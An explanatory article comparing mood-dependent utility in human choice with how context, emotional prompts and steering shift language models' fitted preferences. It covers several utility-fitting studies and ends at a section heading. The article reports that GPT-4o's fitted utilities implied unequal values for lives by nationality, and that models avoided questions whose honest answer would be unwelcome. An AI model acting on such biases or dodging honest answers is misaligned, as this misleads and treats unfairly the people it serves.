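# How context shifts language models' preferences, compared with mood-dependent utility in people

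## How mood changes people's choices, and what a comparable state in a language model would be

A mood can change what a person chooses even when its cause has nothing to do with the choice. A football fan whose team has just scored may give more to charity, and a driver angry about a parking ticket may accept a gamble they would turn down on a calm day. Psychologists have run experiments on such effects since the 1970s, and some economists have made mood a variable in the utility function, which describes what a person wants. Large language models also choose differently after different text, some of which has no bearing on the decision. How far the comparison holds depends first on what moods do to people, and the evidence on that is well known but patchy.

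### Utility, preference and risk

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If Maria would rather have tea than coffee, and coffee than water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 30, 20 and 10. She doesn't need to have any numbers in mind, but her preferences do have to be consistent. If she also preferred water to tea, her preferences would run in a circle, and no set of numbers could represent them. Economists call the property that rules out such circles transitivity.

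Nobody can observe a preference directly. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from choices, and the inference is most convincing when the chooser faces the consequences. For example, a commuter who pays for the train every morning, although a cheaper bus runs, reveals a preference for the train. A *stated preference* comes from what people say about hypothetical options, as when the same commuter tells a survey that they would cycle if the city built a bike lane. The two can differ because people give up nothing by stating a preference.

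Most decisions involve chance. The standard theory for these is *expected utility*, in which you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 whatever the weather, going without is worth 10 if the day stays dry, and getting soaked is worth 0. Going without has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so carrying the umbrella is the better choice. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, trace the theory to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. It is considered a norm of rational choice because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that it follows from a few simple axioms, including transitivity.

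*Risk aversion* means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. A worker who takes a fixed $3,000 a month over a commission job that pays $2,000 or $4,000 with equal chance is risk averse. Expected utility theory explains this by the shape of the utility curve. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, dropping from $3,000 to $2,000 lowers utility more than rising from $3,000 to $4,000 raises it.

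### Mood inside the utility function

The standard theory of choice can account for some emotions. Rick and Loewenstein point out that people can predict how an outcome will make them feel and count that feeling as part of its utility. Emotions felt at the moment of choice are harder for the theory to explain, especially *incidental* emotions, which have causes unrelated to the decision, such as a television programme that happens to be on while an investor phones a broker. These emotions are by definition irrelevant to the consequences of the choice, and the theory says that only consequences count.

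Hermalin and Isen (1999), in *The Effect of Affect on Economic and Strategic Decision Making*, proposed to put the feeling into the model. ("Affect" is the psychologists' word for emotional feeling.) They argued that this single change can account for a wide variety of behaviour, and a later version of their model appeared in the journal *Quantitative Marketing and Economics* in 2008. The idea is easiest to see in notation. A standard chooser picks the available outcome *x* with the highest value of *u*(*x*). A chooser whose current affect *a* matters picks the one with the highest value of

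*u*(*x*, *a*)

where *a* is fixed at whatever it happens to be when the person chooses. Change *a* and the ranking of the outcomes may change, though the outcomes have not.

Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2020), in *Mood and Economic Decision-Making*, use the same form, with mood and money as the two arguments, and work out what follows. Take a donor with an endowment *w* who gives *c* of it to charity. The donor chooses *c* to maximise

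*u*(mood, *w* − *c*) + *β* × *u*(recipient's mood, *c*)

where *β* is the weight that the donor puts on the recipient's welfare. Kessler and colleagues assume that an extra dollar adds less utility when the donor is in a good mood, much as it adds less when the donor is rich. A rise in mood then makes each donated dollar a smaller sacrifice, while its value to the recipient stays the same, so the donor gives more. Had they assumed that good moods make money *more* valuable, the same equation would predict smaller gifts. Putting mood into the utility function therefore predicts very little until somebody says how mood and money interact, and only experiments can settle that.

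Mood-dependent utility is also easy to confuse with utility that depends on the state in which an outcome arrives. A cold drink is worth more on a hot afternoon than on a frosty one. A shopper who buys drinks in the morning for a hot afternoon can allow for this with steady preferences, by treating "a cold drink in the heat" and "a cold drink in the frost" as two outcomes with different utilities. Mood, as the model above treats it, is more like the hunger of a shopper who buys far too much food for next week, when the hunger will be long gone. The hunger changes the shopper's state while choosing, and relabelling the outcomes can't account for it, because next week's dinners are the same whether the shopper was hungry or full. A mood can also last until the outcome arrives, in which case both effects are present. An experimenter can separate them by letting time pass between the choice and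 the payoff.

### What happiness does to choices

Kessler and colleagues' own experiment does this. They sat 64 people down in New York sports bars to watch one of two live American football games, in December 2013 and January 2014. At commercial breaks, about 15 times over the evening, the subjects reported their happiness on a seven-point scale and made choices in four tasks:

- how much of $40 to give to a charity of their choice;
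- how much to bid for a consumer good, such as headphones;
- how much to bid for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of paying $40;
- how much to send to an anonymous partner in a trust game, where the experimenters tripled the money and the partner decided how much to send back.

At the end of the evening, a computer picked one choice at random and paid out only on that one. A fan who gave generously after a second-quarter touchdown would face any cost hours later, in whatever mood they were in after the game.

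Something else, such as good news from work, might make people both happier and more generous. Kessler and colleagues therefore looked only at the part of happiness that they could predict from the game. They took the chance of each fan's team winning from a sports statistics website and, in a second analysis, from the fan's own running estimate. The table gives the change in each choice, in percentage points of the maximum possible, for one extra point of happiness. Standard errors are in brackets, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

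| Choice | Using the website's odds | Using the fan's own odds |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | +4.1 (1.7)* | +4.4 (2.1)* |
| Bid for the consumer good | +0.9 (1.7) | +0.8 (0.8) |
| Bid for the gamble | +2.6 (2.3) | +1.4 (1.8) |
| Money sent in the trust game | +3.6 (3.5) | +6.7 (3.4)* |
| Money returned in the trust game | −2.6 (3.2) | +2.6 (1.9) |

Charitable donations changed with happiness in both analyses. Trust did so only in the analysis that uses the fans' own estimates of the odds, which is weaker because general optimism could raise a fan's estimate, happiness and trust together. Bids for the consumer good and the gamble showed no significant effect in either analysis. The charity effect is small. Going from certain defeat to certain victory raised happiness by about one point, which corresponds to a change of about $1.70 in a donation from the $40, and more than half the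 subjects never changed their donation during the evening. In the stricter analysis, the charity estimate is 2.4 times its standard error, so it would not be significant after a strict correction for testing five outcomes.

An older laboratory experiment measured the utility curves themselves. Isen, Nygren and Ashby (1988), in *Influence of Positive Affect on the Subjective Utility of Gains and Losses*, recruited 110 students, handed 53 of them a small bag of candy just before the task, and gave the other 57 nothing. Each student held 20 poker chips that stood for course credit and expected to play ten of the chosen gambles for that credit. (Nobody's credit was really at risk, as the students learned afterwards.)

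Every gamble turned on an unnamed event with a probability of one half. In the opening round the student compared a certain loss of 10 points with a gamble that would either lose *A* points or win 10, and the computer varied *A* to find where the student switched from one to the other. Isen and colleagues set the utility of losing 10 points at −1 and of winning 10 points at +1, which the theory allows because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. At the switching point the two options are equally good, so

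(−1) + (−1) = *v*(−*A*) + 1

which makes the utility of losing *A* points −3. A student who cared only about average points would switch at *A* = 30. Later rounds used the values already found to locate the losses worth −5 and −7 and the gains worth +3, +5 and +7.

Losses weighed more heavily on the students given candy. For them, a loss of about 34 points had a utility of −3 and a loss of 70 points had a utility of −7, compared with 39 and 86 points for the other students. All the differences for losses were significant, but none of those for gains were. Isen and colleagues suggest that happy people have more to lose, since a bad result would take away their good mood as well as their chips. That explanation is partly about the mood people are in when they lose, and the study's design can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

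The evidence for a contrast between losses and gains is weaker than it looks. At the top of the scale, students with candy needed a gain 15% smaller than the others to reach +7, which is close to the 18% difference at −7; the gain figures were just noisier. Isen and colleagues tested directly whether the gap between losses and gains was wider in the happy group and found no significant difference. The data do support a steeper curve for losses among happy students.

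That fits poorly with the idea that a good mood works like extra wealth. Kessler and colleagues use that idea, plus one further assumption about the utility curve, to predict that happy people will take more risks with gambles. Isen and colleagues considered a related idea, that happy people evaluate gambles as if they had already won something, but rejected it because it implies a flatter curve on both sides. The sports-bar gamble doesn't settle the question because it showed no significant effect. Nobody has yet established whether happiness makes people more or less willing to take risks, and the answer may well depend on whether the situation draws attention to a possible loss.

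### Fear, anger, and wanting versus expecting

Negative moods do not all affect choices in the same way. Much early work distinguished only between feeling good and feeling bad, and *All Negative Moods are Not equal* criticises it for ignoring the differences between anger, anxiety and sadness. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, argued that each emotion shapes how people interpret a situation. In their theory, anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, fear comes with a lack of both, and these interpretations carry over into unrelated judgments. Angry people should therefore take risks and fearful people avoid them, although both feel bad.

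They reported four experiments. In one, 75 students chose between a certain result and a gamble in an imaginary disease outbreak. Fearful students leaned towards the certain result and angry students towards the gamble, whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost. In two others, with 601 and 118 participants, people estimated their chances of experiencing various life events, from heart attacks to marrying someone wealthy. Angry people were optimistic, more like happy people than fearful ones. In the fourth, they induced fear or anger instead of measuring it, and found the same contrast between the two emotions.

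The paper had nearly 5,000 citations by March 2022, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication by then. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, later repeated the first three experiments with 780 Americans online. They found support for the theory's predictions about optimism in general but not for those about risk preference. In their manuscript, angrier people did prefer the gamble (a coefficient of 0.42, with fear and happiness held constant), while fear made no detectable difference (−0.08). The plain correlation between anger and risk-seeking was only 0.10. Lu and colleagues also noticed that some of the original p-values, such as 0.055 and 0.08, were significant only on a one-sided test.

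Lu and colleagues measured how angry or fearful people generally are, so their result concerns temperament more than mood. The evidence on passing emotions comes from other studies. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* found, in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11th, that fear raised people's estimates of risk and anger lowered them, including when the researchers induced these emotions. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites a gambling experiment with real stakes by Kugler, Connolly and Ordonez, in which angry participants took more risks than fearful ones. This comparison cannot show whether anger increased risk-taking, fear reduced it, or both.

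Much of this evidence concerns what people expect rather than what they want. Someone who thinks a heart attack unlikely may skip a check-up without minding heart attacks any less. In expected utility terms, a mood can change a choice by changing the probabilities a person assigns, so the change in choice doesn't prove that their utility function has shifted. Earlier studies had found that happy people think winning more likely and losing less likely, which ought to make them bolder. Isen and colleagues therefore fixed every probability at one half, which removed the most obvious way for optimism to distort the result. Lerner and Keltner's questions about life events measure only expectations, and that part of their theory has held up better.

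### Disrupted choice or changed preferences

One explanation of how a mood could change someone's choices is that emotion disrupts the process of choosing. The person has the same preferences as before but acts on them less reliably, contradicts earlier answers, or stops weighing the options. A rival explanation is that emotion changes the preferences themselves. The person can still choose consistently in each mood, but ranks the options differently when angry than when calm.

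A single changed choice could mean either that a mood disrupted someone's decision-making or that it changed their preferences. To tell which, an experimenter has to ask the same person many related questions in the same mood and count the contradictions. If the mood disrupted their decision-making, they should show more circular preferences and waver more when a question is repeated. If it changed their preferences, they should rank the options differently but contradict themselves no more than in a calm mood. The same test works on a language model.

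In people, Isen and colleagues' data allow a small test of whether mood changes preferences or just makes choices less consistent. Their procedure located the −5 and +5 points twice each, by different routes. If candy had made the students' choices less consistent, the two estimates of each point should have been further apart in the happy group, which received it. On average they were 1.8 and 4.7 points apart with candy, and 6.0 and 11.1 points apart without, and none of these gaps was significant. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but the standard errors imply that the gap varied from student to student by about 19 and 35 points in the happy group and 26 and 43 in the other. The happy students were therefore, if anything, more consistent. This favours changed preferences, at least for a mood as mild as the pleasure of free candy.

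Stronger feelings may work differently. Rick and Loewenstein hold that an intense enough emotion can drive behaviour directly and shut out deliberation. One of their examples is an experiment by Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein, in which sexually aroused men were less likely than others to say they would use a condom. Their beliefs about the risk of pregnancy had not changed, so a shift in expectations does not explain the difference. But the result does not show whether arousal changed the men's priorities or stopped them from considering those priorities.

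Combining choices made in different moods can also make preferences look disrupted when they are not. Suppose that Maria ranks tea over coffee over water when calm, and coffee over water over tea when gloomy. If she chooses between tea and coffee and between coffee and water on a calm day, and between water and tea on a gloomy one, her choices form a cycle (tea over coffee, coffee over water, water over tea), although she was consistent on both days. Economists' statistical models of choice add a random shock to the utility of each option, usually without an explanation of where it comes from. Kessler and colleagues similarly suggest that some of these shocks may be moods that nobody recorded.

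### What counts as a state in a language model

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it processes text, and in ordinary use these stay the same from one conversation to the next. The text in the context window, which includes instructions, documents and conversation, does change, and so do the activations, the internal numbers the model computes from that text. Researchers can also change the model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the activations, which they call steering. The model's *state*, which is comparable to a person's mood, is everything in the context and activations, including any steering, that can influence its choice, apart from the options themselves.

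The definition does not require the model to feel anything, and it covers far more than mood. Even today's date in the instructions is part of the state. An experimenter can recreate a model's context exactly by supplying the same text again, but cannot return a person to exactly the same mood. A model that picks its words partly at random can still choose differently in the same state, so the state determines how often the model chooses each option.

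Text can change those frequencies for very different reasons. Suppose a model has to choose between a certain $50 and a coin toss that pays $120 on heads. If the text adds that the coin is biased towards tails, this is *relevant information* that gives the model good reason to take the $50, and a chooser with perfectly stable preferences would switch too. If the text instructs the model to answer as a reckless gambler and it picks the toss, the model is *playing a part as instructed*, and its choice may not show what it prefers without the instruction. But if the text before the question is a story about the death of a family dog, and the model now chooses the $50 more often, neither explanation seems to apply. The story is *irrelevant to the decision but still shifts the choice*, and only this case closely resembles incidental mood in people.

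Mood effects are harder to separate from the effects of information and instructions in practice. A prompt that opens with "You are furious" may be meant to induce anger, but it is also an instruction, and a model that follows it may be acting. A sad story may carry information if the model takes it as a sign that the person asking is grieving and would want a cautious answer. Human experiments have the same problem. A bag of candy lifts the mood, but it also shows that the experimenter is generous. Kessler and colleagues had to argue that the football could affect their subjects' choices only through mood, and they asked every subject about betting, since a fan with money on the game would have a financial reason to spend more after a touchdown. An experiment on a language model needs a similar argument that the emotional text gives the model no information or instructions. That argument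 is harder to make, because models learn in training to treat the text they are given as one or the other.

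## How a utility function is fitted to a model's choices

Telling a changed preference from a disrupted one takes many choices made in the same state, and some way to summarise them. Researchers usually ask the model to choose between pairs of outcomes and then fit a utility function to its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a version of this procedure that later studies have built on. It has five steps:

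1. Write a list of outcomes. Theirs had 500, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.
2. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B", so it cannot call them equal.
3. Ask again with the outcomes in the opposite order, and repeat. Mazeika and colleagues collected ten answers in each order and recorded how often each outcome won.
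4. Find the utilities that best reproduce those frequencies.
5. Use these utilities to predict the model's choices between pairs that played no part in the fitting.

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of them. They began with a random selection, fitted rough utilities, and then concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value or had rarely come up. An experimenter learns very little from asking a model to choose between outcomes of obviously different value, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike.

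Swapping the order matters because models often favour an option because of its position. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option that was. It had a definite preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They support this interpretation with the finding that the fitted utilities predicted unseen choices better after the averaging.

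### The Thurstonian model

The fitting step needs a rule that connects utilities to frequencies. Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian model*, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed the idea in 1927. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and a noise level σ. For every choice, the chooser in effect draws a utility for each option from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and picks the option with the higher draw. The difference between the two draws also follows a bell curve, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². Option A wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

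P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

A computer adjusts the means and noise levels until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones. They cannot be close if many of the preferences are circular, so a good fit is evidence that the choices follow a consistent order, particularly when it also predicts choices between pairs left out of the fitting.

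Even a perfect fit does not determine the zero point or the scale of the utilities. Adding 5 to every mean does not change the differences between them, and doubling every mean and noise level does not change the fraction in the formula.

A model's choices give only limited evidence of how a mood affects its utilities. If a sad story lowered the utility of every outcome by the same amount, the model would choose as before, and an experimenter could not detect the change. If the model chose more decisively after the story, the experimenter could not tell from the choices alone whether its utilities had moved further apart or its noise had shrunk. They can, however, detect a change in the order of the outcomes, or in the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities.

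### How pooling two states can hide a reversal

Suppose a model chooses between A and B after a neutral text and again after a sad story. The noise level is 0.5 for both options in both cases, so the denominator is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The story raises B's utility and doesn't change A's.

| State | μA | μB | How often the model chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the neutral text | 1.0 | 0.4 | Φ(0.6 / 0.71) ≈ 80% |
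| After the sad story | 1.0 | 1.2 | Φ(−0.2 / 0.71) ≈ 39% |
| Both states, pooled equally | | | about 60% |

The model strongly prefers A in one state and prefers B, though less strongly, in the other, so the pooled figure looks like a mild, noisy preference for A.

The Thurstonian model doesn't reveal this shift, because its noise term can account for it. A fit with μB at 0.8, halfway between the two true values, and σB raised from 0.5 to 0.64 also predicts that the language model will choose A 60% of the time. A researcher who saw only this fit would conclude that the language model is slightly inconsistent in how it values B.

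Checking the fit on unseen pairs may not reveal the reversal either. If the test questions come from the same mixture of states, the model still chooses A most of the time, and the prediction counts as correct. To find the reversal, the researcher has to fit each state separately, as some later studies do for different task settings, or fit the utilities in one state and test them in the other.

### Coherence and robustness in Utility Engineering

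Mazeika and colleagues ran their procedure on 23 models, 18 with publicly available weights and 5 proprietary. The fit improved with the models' general ability, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects (correlation 0.76). GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its preferred outcome in 92% of unseen pairs, compared with 50.3% when the same procedure was applied to random answers. On average, GPT-4o chose its favoured outcome in a pair 90% of the time. Random answers would give 59%, since 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

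Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities predicted models' answers outside the forced choice. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. More capable models also followed expected utility theory more closely when the options were lotteries. These answers are still stated preferences, though, because the models never receive what they choose.

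To find out whether the utilities depended on how they asked, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and its smaller sibling GPT-4o mini with several changes to the prompt:

- they translated it into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish;
- they altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors;
- they rephrased the question;
- they replaced the labels A and B with others, such as 1 and 2 or Red and Blue;
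- they put a software bug report, some code and the model's attempted repair before the question.

The utilities correlated strongly across all of these versions. In the software test, the researchers also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes as they revealed more of the technical material, and these utilities barely changed.

This is good evidence that the answers are not an accident of formatting, but weaker evidence that nothing important changed. The outcomes range from kayaks to asteroid strikes, so two sets of utilities can correlate almost perfectly even when many neighbouring outcomes swap places. None of these changes resembles a mood, and a person's preferences would probably also stay much the same after a change of font or an hour of reading computer code.

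Mazeika and colleagues did find a large effect when they told a model to answer as a particular American politician. The resulting utilities depended heavily on which politician. Those for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. The researchers used these personas to simulate other people, so they did not count the differences as instability in the model.

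### Why exchange rates need care

Fitted utilities also yield *exchange rates*, which state how much of one good a model treats as equal in value to another. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different quantities of each good, such as lives in a given country, and fitted a curve of the form

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

to the utility of *N* units. Two quantities with the same utility count as a fair exchange. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if someone asks it outright.

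On LessWrong, an online forum with many AI safety researchers, Olli Järviniemi objected to reading these exchange rates literally. The experiment asked GPT-4o which of two described states of the world it would prefer, and the rates are calculated from many such answers. It did not have the model advise a government or compare charities, where people who hear of such a rate are likely to imagine it sacrificing ten Americans for one Japanese person.

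The calculation can also make a modest preference look extreme. If two goods have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*. With a slope of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, a rate of ten to one requires a utility gap of 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46. With noise levels of 0.5, a model with that gap would favour one country over the other about 74% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. That is a real bias, but a much weaker one than "ten lives for one" suggests. A state that moved one country's utility by 0.46 would also change the exchange rate tenfold.

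A further difficulty is that the outcomes are pieces of news, whose value depends on what the model already believes. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that thinks cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to learning that it has been. They found little distortion from this in practice, but they did not fix a common starting point for the models.

### Making models do what they choose

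The evidence is stronger if the choices have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten developers carry out the task they picked. Each model wrote its choice on the first line and then began the work. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstonian one. It gives each option a single score *s*, with no separate noise level, and uses a slightly different curve:

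P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*A − *s*B + *α*))

The extra term *α* measures how much the model favours whichever option comes first, so the scores exclude that effect. The scores are in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same job, one with twice as many items as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Models generally chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, even when Wang and colleagues compared jobs that required the same amount of text, so a simple preference for writing less can't explain the difference.

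In another comparison, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but Wang and colleagues wrote some to match what models produce when told to write about anything they like. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all other types. They were the only artificial questions, so something else about them may have contributed. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, by about 310 points with other features held constant. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was usually over 600 points, so a model would choose the most popular type over the least popular about 97% of the time.

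The last experiment used tasks from GDPval, a set of professional work assignments that OpenAI compiled. The models tended to favor technical and scientific work over real estate. They agreed less about sectors of work than about types of question, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for question types.

More capable models were again more coherent. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. Part of this correlation came from weaker models that chose options by their position. In the GDPval experiment, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1, so the content of the tasks had little effect on its choices. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with strong position effects, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions but only −0.25 for the GDPval tasks, too weak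 to distinguish from zero with 13 models.

These results answer the objection that models merely state preferences, at least for preferences about tasks, because the choice determined what the model had to do next. Nobody knows whether sorting words is a burden to a model, and Wang and colleagues take no position on that. Their experiments provide less evidence about whether preferences are stable across states, because each used one standard prompt. They did find that models preferred questions written in a distressed tone, but there the emotion is part of one option, so it could attract the model without changing how it values anything else.

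### Testing for consistency in choices about risk

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. Each model had to reply with a single letter.

A language model produces that letter by computing a score, or *logit*, for every word or word fragment it could write next. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster proved that choosing with these probabilities is equivalent to treating the logits as utilities, adding random noise to each, and picking the option with the highest total. For the seven models with open weights, they could therefore read the strength of a preference from the logits instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

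Before estimating attitudes to risk, the study tested whether the choices met six conditions that economists expect of a stable preference. A score of 1 on a condition means that the model fully met that condition.

| Condition | What would violate it | Scores across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Preferring a portfolio with a lower return and more risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Switching from one portfolio to another without a point of indifference between | 1.000 for all |
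| Transitivity | Circular preferences | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Completeness | Replying with something other than one of the letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Changing the odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |
| Reflexivity | Favouring one of two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |

The models did well when the portfolios' return and risk gave them a reason to choose, and badly when only the presentation differed. The low reflexivity scores are less worrying than they look, because either choice is equally good when the portfolios are identical. Buchanan and Foster also measured how often the open-weight models chose by position. The models never did so when one portfolio was clearly better, but they did in 14% of choices that traded return against risk and 42% of those where the portfolios were designed to be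 equally good. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' view that models fall back on position when they have no strong preference.

For each model, Buchanan and Foster then estimated how heavily risk counted against a portfolio. With *r* for the expected return and *s* for the standard deviation, both in per cent, they assumed the utility

V = *r* − *β*(*r*² + *s*²)

A positive *β* means the model is risk averse. *β* was positive for all 12 models, from about 0.003 for two of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3.

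The difference in *β* is large enough to change decisions. For example, one portfolio might return 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The model chooses the riskier portfolio when *β* is 0.0031, because the utilities are 5.2 and 7.8, but chooses the safer one when *β* is 0.0114, because they are then 3.0 and −3.6.

The estimates also depended on the wording. Buchanan and Foster gave the open-weight models the same choices in two other versions, one laid out compactly and one with neutral synonyms. Every estimate stayed positive, but some moved a great deal:

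| Model | *β*, original wording | *β*, compact layout | *β*, neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

With the original wording, the most risk-averse of the 12 models had a *β* nearly four times that of the least risk-averse. For Llama 3.1, changing only the layout reduced *β* by a factor of about 60, to nearly zero. The finding that every model is risk averse is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the models by risk aversion. Asking four of the models to reason before answering also changed their estimates, raising two and lowering two.

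The method seems sound. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 towards *β* values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and recovered 0.00009 and 0.0046 from portfolio choices that were not in the training data. A change in the estimate when the wording changes is therefore more likely to reflect a real change in how the model chooses than a measurement error.

### Which states the studies varied

All three studies found more order in models' choices than answering at random or purely by position could produce, but this doesn't establish that the models have a utility function. The studies differ in how much of the model's state they changed while looking for that order.

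| Study | What it varied in the state | What it held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Language, formatting, wording, labels and order; earlier text about software; persona, in a separate simulation of politicians | No emotional text before the choice |
| Wang and colleagues | Order of the options | One English prompt for each experiment, with no persona, earlier conversation or emotional text |
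| Buchanan and Foster | Order and labels; three wordings; reasoning before the answer, in four models | A fresh session for every choice, always about a portfolio, with no persona or emotional text |

None of these tests used anything like the candy or the football game that psychologists and economists have used to study how mood affects people's choices. A model could pass them all and still rank the outcomes differently after reading a sad story.

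## Emotional prompts and attitudes to risk

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write about things that made them anxious, then placed these texts before an anxiety questionnaire and a test of social stereotypes. Of the twelve models they tested, six answered the questionnaire consistently enough to study further. All six scored higher for anxiety after an anxious text than after a neutral one.

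The stereotype test used short, ambiguous stories. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The unbiased answer is that the story doesn't give enough information to tell. In a regression that also included the anxiety score, anxious texts roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer compared with no text. But neutral texts, such as a paragraph on the invention of the chocolate chip cookie, also roughly doubled the odds, and a higher anxiety score raised them only a little more. An experimenter who compares emotional text only with no text can therefore mistake the effect of an extra paragraph for the effect of an emotion.

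Attitudes to risk reveal more about a utility function than stereotypes, which reveal little. They also let us compare models with people, who tend to prefer the safe option when afraid and the gamble when angry.

### A sure amount or a gamble

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid either a prize or nothing. The sure amounts were $10, $20, $50 and $100, and the probability of winning the prize ranged from 30% to 70%. They set the prize so that the gamble's average payoff was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. They used three wordings and randomized the order of the options.

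They describe the model's attitude to risk with three formulas. One gives the utility of an amount of money:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^*ρ*

If *ρ* is 1, every dollar adds the same utility. If *ρ* is below 1, the chooser is risk averse. For example, a chooser might have to pick between a 60% chance of $100 and a sure $50. With *ρ* = 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 = 60 and the sure amount has a utility of 50, so the chooser prefers the gamble. With *ρ* = 0.7, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100^0.7, or about 15.1, and the sure amount has a utility of 50^0.7, or about 15.5, so the chooser prefers the sure $50.

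A chooser may also give a probability more or less weight than its stated value. A formula from the economist Drazen Prelec allows for this:

*w*(*p*) = exp(−*β*(−ln *p*)^*α*)

If *α* and *β* are both 1, then *w*(*p*) = *p*, and the chooser uses the stated probabilities unchanged. A higher *β* means more pessimism. For example, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, *w*(*p*) is *p*², so a 60% chance counts as 36%. A chooser with these weights would take the sure $50 even with *ρ* = 1. An *α* below 1 inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones.

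The last formula turns the difference in value between the options into a probability of gambling:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*τ*Δ + *b*)), where Δ = *w*(*p*) × *G*^*ρ* − *S*^*ρ*

Here *τ* measures how strongly the choice responds to the payoffs, and *b* is a constant leaning towards or away from gambling. In the example with *ρ* = 1, Δ is 60 − 50 = 10. A chooser with *τ* = 0.3 and *b* = 0 gambles 95% of the time. If *b* drops to −5, the chooser gambles only 12% of the time, although the payoffs and the utility of money are the same.

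Tak and colleagues measured attitudes to losses with a different task, in which the model could accept or refuse a coin toss that would either win *G* or lose *L*. Both amounts ranged from $5 to $14. They fitted

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*c*₀ + *c*₁ × *G* + *c*₂ × *L*))

and took *λ* = −*c*₂/*c*₁ as the loss-aversion ratio. When *c*₀ is zero, a chooser with *λ* = 1.5 needs a possible gain of $15 to risk losing $10.

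They tried to produce emotions in two ways. *Emotional prompts* told the model to pretend to be a person feeling a given emotion, listed things such a person might say, and specified how strong the feeling was. *Steering* left the prompt alone. Tak and colleagues used a collection of emotional and neutral texts to find a direction in the model's activations for each emotion, and added it while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. (Anthropic later found emotion vectors in one of its own models.)

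### The effects of fear, anger and sadness

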